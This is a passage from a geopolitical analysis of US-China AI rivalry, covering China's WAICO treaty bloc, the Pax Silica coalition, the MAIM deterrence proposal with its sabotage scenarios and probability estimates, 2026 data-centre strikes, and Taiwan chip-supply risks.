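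The other approach is to release American models that can compete. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The first group of recommendations in the House committee's report is also titled "Build the American Alternative". Good American open models would give other countries a free alternative to Chinese ones and would probably win back some developers. Chinese laboratories and the Russian army could also use them for free. The United States could use these models to keep its influence over what the world builds on, but only by giving up some of the exclusivity that the coalition was supposed to trade for support.

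## China's counter-bloc and the contest for other countries

Free Chinese models give other countries an alternative to the coalition's technology, and since July 2026 China has also offered them an alternative to joining the coalition. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, is the nearest thing to a rival bloc in AI, and 38 states have signed its founding agreement. But WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and the agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. By early November, only China had ratified it.

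### From a speech to a treaty

President Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In the text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN panel on science and technology, Beijing asked governments to give development and security equal weight and to agree on rules through dialogue. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles: that states should respect each other's sovereignty over the use of AI, and that AI should be a global public good that narrows the gap between rich and poor countries.

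China first pursued these ideas inside the United Nations. Basu (2026) recounts in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution in 2024 that connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China also chairs, with Zambia, a UN group of about eighty members on building AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. Basu sees this as a change of method. Chinese companies had long exported telecoms networks and facial recognition systems to poorer countries, and Beijing now wanted to shape the rules and institutions too.

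Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, along with a 13-point action plan for governing AI. Chinese officials said it would bring countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards closer together and leave the UN as the "main channel", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*. Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

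On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His presence helped China present the body as a complement to the UN, although the two are legally separate. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

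### What the agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO's functions include training, joint research, support for open-source software and a platform that matches members who need AI products with members who can supply them. It is also meant to align members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. He describes no obligation for members to adopt a Chinese standard or refuse American technology.

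A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If it can't, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories were full members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for China.

WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the UN's Universal Postal Union, under which poor countries pay less. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, if its Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. SESEC reports that WAICO's leadership and governance are still unsettled. Even without a veto, China could have a lot of influence if it ends up providing most of the money and staff.

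China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. Magliveras worries that because the agreement needs only three ratifications, WAICO could start work with hardly any members and then struggle to attract the rest. Members can leave with at least a year's notice.

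### Who signed and who stayed out

SESEC names 37 of the signatories: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). According to a Chinese estimate, they account for nearly half of the world's land and population, though more than a third of those people are in China.

Asia Society notes that no major Western democracy has joined, and the magazine India's World expects none to. Some of the largest developing countries are also missing from SESEC's list, including India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

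India's absence is especially awkward for China because both countries belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) and BRICS. The SCO is a security and economic group whose leading members are China and Russia. Its leaders have agreed to coordinate AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to invest in AI through the group's consortium of banks, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Nine SCO members have signed the WAICO agreement, but India has not. BRICS issued its own statement on governing AI in 2025, and China set up a BRICS AI centre in Shanghai in January that year. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which are also BRICS members, have not joined WAICO either.

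Some commentators call WAICO an offshoot of BRICS. It has attracted many more countries than BRICS has, but not all of BRICS's own members. BRICS works by consensus, which lets India block its decisions. A new organisation may also have appealed to Beijing because India would not have that power in it.

### What members get

China's most specific promise is 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, an average of 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. It plans to provide them through cooperation centres with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the African Union and ASEAN, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Xi has also promised an AI weather-warning system. Countries can already download China's open models without joining any organisation, and China has too few advanced chips to give away much compute.

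WAICO can more easily offer its members a say. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, presents it as a way to strengthen developing countries' representation. Most of these countries had little say in Pax Silica's declaration or the EU's AI law, but as members they would have a seat on WAICO's Council.

Beijing also promises to respect digital sovereignty, by which it means that each government decides how people use AI on its territory and whose technology it buys. That appeals to rulers who want to censor the internet, but also to governments that just don't want to depend on Washington. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments published by the Central European institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that in practice the principle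 means accepting state control of information. Basu adds that a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people used it. Countries that adopt Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington could therefore lose some independence to Beijing.

The two groupings offer quite different things.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, not yet in force in early November 2026 |
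| Size | 25 signatories in October 2026 | 38 signatories in November 2026 |
| Typical member | US ally, or a supplier of minerals, energy or capital | Developing country with little AI industry |
| Main subject | Supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres | Training, standards, open-source software and trade in AI products |
| Main attraction | American technology and investment | A say in the rules, and Chinese training and technology |

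Pax Silica has more to offer a government that wants to build large data centres. WAICO asks less of its members and is open to any state its Council approves, including the many countries with no minerals, capital or chip factories to contribute to a supply chain.

China stands to gain mainly in diplomacy and trade. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, expects WAICO to broaden China's range of partners, give it a standing group of supporters at the UN and open channels for Chinese AI. Basu thinks Beijing will use the organisation to agree positions before bringing them to the UN. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) point out in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can help its companies keep an edge abroad. The matching platform could also help Chinese companies find paying customers for services built around their open models.

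### The "choose sides" letter

On 14 August 2026, four weeks after the signing, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter asking other governments to choose between Pax Silica and competing initiatives (*US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, carried by the Jerusalem Post). The draft was addressed to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI opportunities in June, including Pax Silica's members and others interested in working with Washington. It read "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and described membership of Pax Silica as a commitment that no state could combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but a US official confirmed to Reuters that Washington meant to exclude countries that also joined the Chinese framework.

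The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances", and within a week China's foreign ministry also objected to American pressure on other countries to take sides. Both Chinese responses were mild, and Beijing had little reason to escalate, since the report supported its claim that the American grouping was closed and its own was open.

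Washington had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), a commentary in the Astana Times. It also had not publicly adopted the position when the story broke. It may have dropped the idea, or held it back because relations with Beijing were improving before the autumn summits. A leaked draft can still have some of the effect of a real letter, because any government thinking of joining WAICO now knows what Washington might do.

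RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from a London defence institute, found in October that Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, does not appear on SESEC's list of WAICO members. A letter to 35 governments would therefore have required only one of them to give something up, so its main purpose was probably to stop the others from following Kazakhstan.

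### Kazakhstan's position

Kazakhstan depends on the United States for the most important part of its AI plans. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Firebird, an American developer, is working with the government on a complex of data centres in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The country's AI minister says the complex will hold 100,000 advanced chips and cost $10 billion. Two of the main Kazakh-language models use weights published by Meta. Another, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI.

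Washington, in turn, needs Kazakhstan's uranium. The country produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Expelling Kazakhstan from a grouping created to secure such supplies would work against the grouping's purpose.

The Kazakh government has not commented publicly on the letter and continues to work with both sides. President Tokayev told the Shanghai conference in July that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. The Astana Times commentary describes his government as giving each power a different role, with Beijing getting Kazakhstan's participation in its new organisation and Washington getting a platform for promoting the Washington Model. The model is a set of voluntary safety rules that six American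 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House in September. On 6 November, Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan held a meeting on AI security in Kazakhstan, which gave the country an agenda of its own.

Pax Silica is supposed to protect sensitive technology from undue access, and Washington is reasonably concerned that the technology could leak through a member with close ties to China and Russia. But membership in WAICO does not give anyone access to chips. Who rents the computers in Ekibastuz matters more for security, and Washington can address that through the conditions on its export licences.

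### How other governments hedge

Most other governments have joined no more than one of the two groups, and they hedge through their business dealings. In the Gulf, Qatar and the Emirates chose Pax Silica and Oman chose WAICO. Seven ASEAN members have signed the WAICO agreement, including Indonesia and Malaysia, which still want American chips for their data centres. Vietnam also signed, despite its long dispute with China over the South China Sea. In Latin America, Brazil chose WAICO and several other countries chose Pax Silica. African members such as Kenya, South Africa and Senegal can accept Chinese training and still buy American software.

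Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not endorsed Beijing's proposed institution. Two months later, 28 governments joined China in signing on to it. But Basu had also argued that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cybersecurity had produced selective cooperation rather than wholesale agreement with their views, and the signatures do not contradict that. Signing requires very little of a government, particularly before it ratifies, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that they have taken China's side.

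### A vehicle for Chinese rules, or an empty shell?

WAICO's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, fears a "tech trap". He thinks China is combining models, training, standards and infrastructure into a package that could tie countries to China more tightly than its loans for roads and ports did. Caster thinks that training officials and setting standards gradually changes what governments regard as normal, and he calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe. Blablová sees WAICO mostly as a container for things China was already doing with individual countries, and notes that Beijing has announced other vague initiatives in recent years.

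Blablová's description fits the evidence so far better. WAICO has no known budget or adopted standards, and China had set up centres with BRICS and Laos before WAICO existed. But Blablová also expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. If she is right, even a weak organisation could help Beijing by bringing buyers and officials together. There would be stronger evidence for Cronin's fear if members began to adopt Chinese technical standards they had resisted, or to vote with China at the UN on questions where they used to differ.

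### Did exclusion create the counter-bloc?

Li proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica's founding declaration, so it probably didn't begin as an answer to Pax Silica. Some observers see it as one, including IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The American chip controls of October 2022 came before all of China's governance proposals, so exclusion from technology may have contributed to them. But Basu traces Beijing's dissatisfaction with American-led internet governance to the 1990s. As with Chinese chipmaking, outside pressure probably added urgency to an older ambition.

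American absence seems to have helped China at least as much as American exclusion did. At the start of 2026, the Trump administration left several bodies that dealt with digital rights and cybersecurity training. At an AI summit in New Delhi early that year, its delegation talked about American "dominance" of AI technology. Governments that wanted help writing rules or training officials were getting less of it from Washington just as China offered more.

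Excluding countries does give Beijing a good argument. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's comparison of an open, Chinese-led path with an American path based on export controls and exclusive groups. The chip rule of November 2026 will make that comparison more persuasive in Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, where most shipments of advanced chips now need an American licence. All three signed the WAICO agreement four months before the rule, so the rule cannot explain why they joined, but it could make them value the organisation more.

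Forcing countries to choose might also change WAICO's membership. At present a government can belong to both groups if it finds both worthwhile. If it had to pick one, a country with large American data-centre projects would probably leave WAICO, while a country with none would have little reason to. WAICO would then be smaller, but its remaining members would depend more on China and have less to lose by following its lead. Kazakhstan has an easier option for now, because it could satisfy Washington by delaying ratification indefinitely without telling Beijing that it had chosen.

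## Sabotage and preventive attack on AI projects

Sabotage might stop an American laboratory from building superintelligence, whereas free models and a rival organisation can only make the coalition less attractive to join. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence system in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Eric Schmidt had co-written the Carnegie and Hoover paper on securing democratic advantage three months earlier.

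### The argument step by step

The argument begins with a state that learns a rival is trying to gain sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems taking over AI research, so that each generation designs the next. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a developer could fit a decade of progress into a year.

The state then concludes that its survival is in danger whether the project goes well or badly. The rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its superintelligence, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten every country, including the one that built it. Even if the threatened state believed a promise of good behaviour, that would not be enough, because the rival could still lose control of the AI by accident.

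A state threatened by a rival's AI project can sabotage it. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres, a steady supply of electricity and many skilled people, and a foreign intelligence service could interfere with any of these using far fewer resources than a war would take. Every government knows that the others can do this. A bid for an AI monopoly would therefore probably fail and might start a war, so a sensible government would not make one.

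Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want governments to make the arrangement more stable. Possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. If governments discuss these steps in advance, they are less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, and finding ways to tell a destabilising project from ordinary AI services.

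MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but the two differ in timing. A nuclear power can wait to be attacked before retaliating, whereas a state that relies on MAIM has to act before the other side's project succeeds, using evidence about what the project might become. Most of the objections to MAIM follow from this difference. Delaney collected the objections and the replies to them, drawing partly on an answer to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja.

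### Can a rival tell when to act?

A rival can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, since China has capable spies and American laboratories probably can't keep them out. He also expects the move from human-level AI to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give China time to notice.

He is less sure that Beijing would understand what it saw. More of the influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China's spies could steal an American project's training plans and Beijing could still fail to foresee how the technology would change the balance of power.

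MAIM also works only if AI improves at a moderate speed. If progress is very fast, the rival finds out too late to stop it. If progress is slow, the rival can catch up or steal the models, so neither side gains a decisive lead that would justify sabotage. Stealing models may not be enough for China, however, because it has much less compute to run them on.

Even a well-informed rival would have trouble deciding when to act, because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is a single, unmistakable event. The obvious threshold is AI that automates AI research, but developers in both countries are already crossing it little by little. A leader could also add compute in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack.

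Defenders of MAIM reply that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has never told Russia exactly what would lead an allied country to shoot down a Russian jet or drone, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. A rival could also show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

The NATO comparison is helpful but inexact. A jet that crosses a border has clearly violated it, and shooting the jet down ends the matter, whereas a growing data centre may be used to train a dangerous system or to answer customers' questions, and destroying it could start a war. Kreps argues, in a RAND collection written with colleagues, that the ambiguous period before AGI makes miscalculation more likely. Uncertainty about the limits might restrain the leader, but it might also lead a nervous rival to attack a harmless project.

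### Would anyone believe the threat?

American AI depends on many data centres, power stations and laboratories in the United States, which has nuclear weapons. A threat to strike hundreds of these sites is hard to believe, because the state making it would risk its own destruction. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences, so Washington might assume it was bluffing.

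The reply is again that the rival would start with the least escalatory options. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a state rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a war at 200. An attack that cuts the chance of domination by 10 percentage points is then worth 10, so it makes sense only if the chance that it leads to war is below 5%. A hidden cyberattack might meet that condition, but missile strikes on another nuclear power almost certainly would not.

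Limited sabotage could therefore become common even if nobody dares to launch a major attack. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that the two sides sabotage each other when they play only once. As an illustration, suppose an attacker loses 1 by carrying out sabotage but gains 3 by slowing its rival, while the victim loses 4. Each side then makes a net gain of 2 by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

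This kind of sabotage would be a nuisance to the leader but might not deter it. The attacks a rival can most credibly threaten are also the least likely to stop a large project. Political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls MAIM compelling but does not want great powers to enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. He would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

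### Would an attack stop the project?

A developer that survives an attack can rebuild. It could move its computers underground, or spread the training of a model over many sites so that losing one matters less. Delaney replies that these defences would take a lot of time and money, and that the rival could use that time to catch up. Compute is also still highly concentrated. A developer that knows intruders have been in its systems may not trust its models enough to use them for military work.

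An attack can also make the target more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its weapons work into secret facilities and greatly expanded it. A delay is useful to the attacker mainly if it leads to something else, such as catching up or an agreement that limits both sides.

Efforts to protect AI projects work against MAIM. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres to remain somewhat vulnerable. That would mean not adopting the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it quietly has less reason to use missiles. The coalition's advocates want better security so that China cannot steal American models, but this would also make American projects harder to watch and disrupt. If they succeed, a frightened rival will have fewer options milder than a missile strike.

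Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND also favour protection in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, but their stated aim is to avoid disaster however the race goes, not to win it. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it. China or Russia could follow the same advice, for instance by making their nuclear forces harder to find.

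### Delaney's estimates

Delaney turns the argument into probabilities. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If China expects this, its attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If China expects this and attacks, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
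| All of the above | about 25% |

He would count China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party were driven from office or China stopped being a great power. He doubts that China expects this, mainly because nuclear weapons might still protect it, as Fearon argues. He finds the strategic logic for a Chinese attack strong but thinks such a step might be very hard for China's institutions to take. He expects Washington to back down more often than not, because American voters care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could also make it easier for Washington to back down by agreeing to slow its own AI development.

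Delaney treats the three claims as largely independent when he multiplies his estimates, but he doesn't need to, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier claims are true. He can't change one estimate and leave the others alone, though, because, as he says himself, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

Suppose Washington credibly promised to retaliate, and the chance that it would back down fell from 60% to 30%. If nothing else changed, the total would fall from 25% to about 13%. But the promise should also discourage China from attacking. If the chance of an effective attack fell to 40%, the total would be about 8%. Similarly, a change that made Washington more likely to back down would also raise the chance of an effective attack. The 25% is therefore quite sensitive to what each government believes about the other.

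The same estimates imply a 42% chance that China feels threatened and carries out attacks that delay the United States by at least six months. In two-fifths of those cases, or about 17% overall, Washington does not back down. Two nuclear powers would then be in a serious conflict, with one attacking the other's industry and the other refusing to stop. The total leaves out this outcome, but any case for MAIM as a safe route to superintelligence has to weigh that 17% against the 25%.

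The definitions may also understate how well deterrence could work. Delaney counts China as responding only if its attacks cause a long delay. If the threat alone persuaded Washington to slow down, MAIM would have succeeded completely with no attacks to count. His numbers are one careful analyst's judgement, more useful for finding where people disagree than as a forecast.

### What leaders believe

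In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of variables that make preventive attack over AGI more or less attractive to a state, and apply it to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it. They reached the same conclusion in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

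MAIM is about attacks by the state that is behind, while Burdette and Demelash point to attacks by the state that is ahead. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons because of it, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that is probably stronger. American officials and generals discussed attacking Soviet atomic plants when the United States had, or had just lost, its nuclear monopoly. China would have to worry that a coalition that reached AGI first might attack Chinese laboratories, which would give China another reason to act before then.

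Their finding about war does not conflict much with Delaney's 25%, because his total includes cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, which could delay a project without causing a war.

Leaders' beliefs matter more than almost anything else in this analysis. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) summarises the RAND finding on whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". In the earlier example, an attack was worth 10 to a state that was certain a rival's superintelligence could dominate it. If its leaders think there is only a one-in-five chance of that, the attack is worth 2, and they should accept no more than a 1% risk of war.

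Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They could explain to governments how powerful AI may become, which could make a preventive attack more tempting, or they could say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. He notes that most people would find it crazy not to inform leaders, but he does not think that settles the question. Anthropic has made the choice harder to avoid by publicly predicting that the leading side could have an overwhelming advantage.

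*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence that beliefs affect decisions. It describes a series of RAND exercise sessions in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had. Participants would not have to live with the results, so the finding is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

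According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could put leaders under especially strong pressure to act early, but it could also discourage them from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. China's leaders may now be cautious for that reason. Military writers such as Hu Xiaofeng have discussed a surprise attack by an enemy with AGI, but President Xi talks publicly about AI as a source of economic growth.

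### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Data centres became military targets in 2026. In March, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Ukrainian drones struck Yandex and Sberbank in October.

The attacks are weak evidence that China or Russia would bomb an American AI project in peacetime. Both attackers were already at war, and there is no sign that either was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, and it struck American property in the Gulf, not on American soil. But because two governments have now struck civilian AI facilities, the attacks do weaken one objection Delaney lists, which is that such strikes lie far outside the accepted rules of international conduct.

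The attacks in the Gulf expose a problem for the coalition, because Pax Silica's Gulf members attract data centres, and sites there are within range of more potential attackers than sites in the United States. A rival that wanted to reduce the coalition's compute could attack a partner's territory, where Washington's promise to retaliate might be less convincing.

In the Russian case, most services came back within about a month, but ruined Nvidia chips may take years to replace. An attack could therefore delay the training of new models for much longer than it interrupts services. The case is only partly comparable to an attack on the United States, because American companies have far more data centres and can buy new chips.

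### When American analysts imagine coming second

Most writing on MAIM is about what China would do if the United States were about to win. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security published on 27 August 2026, Jacob Stokes also considers the opposite case. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI exists or is about to. He divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may be hard to distinguish if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives, which is the same difficulty that critics find in MAIM.

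Stokes recommends that Washington run a simulation to work out when and how it might intervene to stop China from acquiring AGI. He also says the United States should be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. The options he discusses range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including strikes before the system is finished. At an online event in early September, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

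Press coverage such as *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) concentrated on the strikes, but Stokes also admitted that they could pull the two countries into full-scale war, and he wants a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what China might or might not do with them later.

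*美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, reports how Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reacted to a US think tank listing the bombing of Chinese AI data centres as an option. Hu wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and respond by attacking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as the United States itself. He also wrote that China should keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, and said his purpose was to deter a war, not to start one.

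Other reactions were less dramatic. A commentary on the Chinese-language site 华侨网 accepted that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argued that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere and that competition over technology is no reason for war. Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in Shanghai, saw the proposal as a sign that the United States was getting anxious, according to Kankan News. None of these people speaks for the Chinese government, which was then preparing for its first formal talks with Washington on AI safety.

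The exchange is useful because each side was imagining itself in the other's usual position. Stokes, an analyst in the leading country, arrived at much the same escalation ladder as Hendrycks and colleagues when he imagined his own side falling behind, even though he doubted that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. If a sceptical American thinks Washington should study strikes, it would be surprising if nobody in China, which actually is behind, were studying strikes on American data centres.

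Hu's response supports a more pessimistic conclusion. He treated China as the target of an attack meant to stop its AI programme, which is the United States' position in MAIM. He wanted China to deter the attack by threatening to retaliate on American soil, and he did not suggest that it slow its programme and negotiate. Hu is a commentator, not an official, and a government might behave differently. But if officials in either country think as he does, Delaney's estimate of a 60% chance that the target backs down is too high.

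A government that studies a preventive attack may still decide against it. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered ways of stopping China from building its first nuclear bomb, including air strikes. They decided against an unprovoked attack about a month before the Chinese test of October 1964, even though China was much weaker than it is today and could not retaliate against American cities.

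## Pressure on Taiwan and on supply chains

A rival could slow American AI without attacking the United States, because most of the chips come from Taiwan. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. According to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026), TSMC produces over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI. The coalition also needs minerals that China mines and refines, and Beijing has already used them to pressure Washington.

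### How far production has moved

New factories in the United States and Japan have changed Taiwan's share less than the size of the investments suggests. The OECD's *The chip landscape* puts Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic chips at 1.55 million wafers a month in September 2025, compared with 0.84 million for the United States and 0.39 million for China. Those figures cover every process below 20 nanometres, including some several generations too old for the best AI chips, so they may overstate US strength in AI chips.

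Taiwan's economy ministry expects the island to make about 85% of the most advanced chips, those below 5 nanometres, in 2030 and 80% in 2036, with the United States making the rest. A new plant in Japan would raise the overseas share by only one or two percentage points, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026).

The ministry has a reason to reassure Taiwanese voters that the industry is staying, but TSMC's plans are consistent with the ministry's forecast. In October 2026 the company said it would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). Its second Arizona plant should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by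 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American production probably won't grow fast enough to matter before the AI competition is decided.

Packaging is a second bottleneck. An AI processor cannot be used until it is joined to its high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (August 2025) that even chips made in Arizona had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC expected to start work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona in 2026, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. Until that plant or another like it is running, a disruption in Taiwan would also hold up much of Arizona's output.

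### Stopping the chips

China might try to cut the coalition off from Taiwan's chips even if it did not expect to get them for itself. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, researchers at two Washington think tanks, think Beijing could be tempted to do this if its leaders came to believe that the United States was close to a real AI breakthrough and that China could not catch up at its current pace. A blockade or an attack on the factories would slow American AI while advancing Beijing's older goal of unification.

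Pressure on Taiwan would spare Beijing the need for a physical strike on American soil, unlike the attacks on data centres that MAIM envisages, but it would be clearly deliberate.

Denial would also work slowly, because the coalition would keep every chip it had already installed. Suppose the coalition has 100 units of compute and expects to add 100 more this year, 90 of them from Taiwan. If that supply stops immediately, the coalition ends the year with 110 units instead of 200, which is a severe setback, but a rival with 10 or 15 units would still be far behind. China would gain a lot only if the interruption lasted for years and its own factories grew quickly during that time.

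The main danger to China would be war with the United States. Sacks's *Paint it black* cites a Bloomberg model in which such a war would cost $10 trillion. China would also lose the Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips that its own laboratories buy, rent or smuggle. As the coalition restricts China's access to Taiwan's chips, China has less to lose by cutting off everyone else's supply. That access is shrinking. In November 2026 Nvidia said it was ending shipments to China of the data-centre chips that Washington had approved, according to Newtalk's *算力缺口「相當大」！* (2026).

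Washington would probably ration the chips it had, give priority to military and frontier AI work, and buy what it could from Samsung and Intel. It would also be under much more pressure to fight than if Taiwan made goods that were easier to replace.

### Inspections, quarantine and blockade

Beijing could instead interrupt Taiwan's trade to gain bargaining power. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships on the pretext of enforcing customs law. In a blockade, its armed forces would cut off the island, which is an act of war. A US congressional commission warned in November 2026 that China was developing the ability to do either without a full invasion, and that either could disrupt the world's chip supply (summarised in Newtalk's *美國會報告揭中國正結合多重手段加大對台灣施壓*, 2026).

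In an AI race, China could begin inspecting ships travelling to and from Taiwan after Washington tightened its chip controls, and offer to stop if Washington relented. Chips usually leave by air, so the inspections would not stop them directly. But Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, and chip factories need a constant supply of electricity. Even a few delayed gas tankers would frighten customers and insurers.

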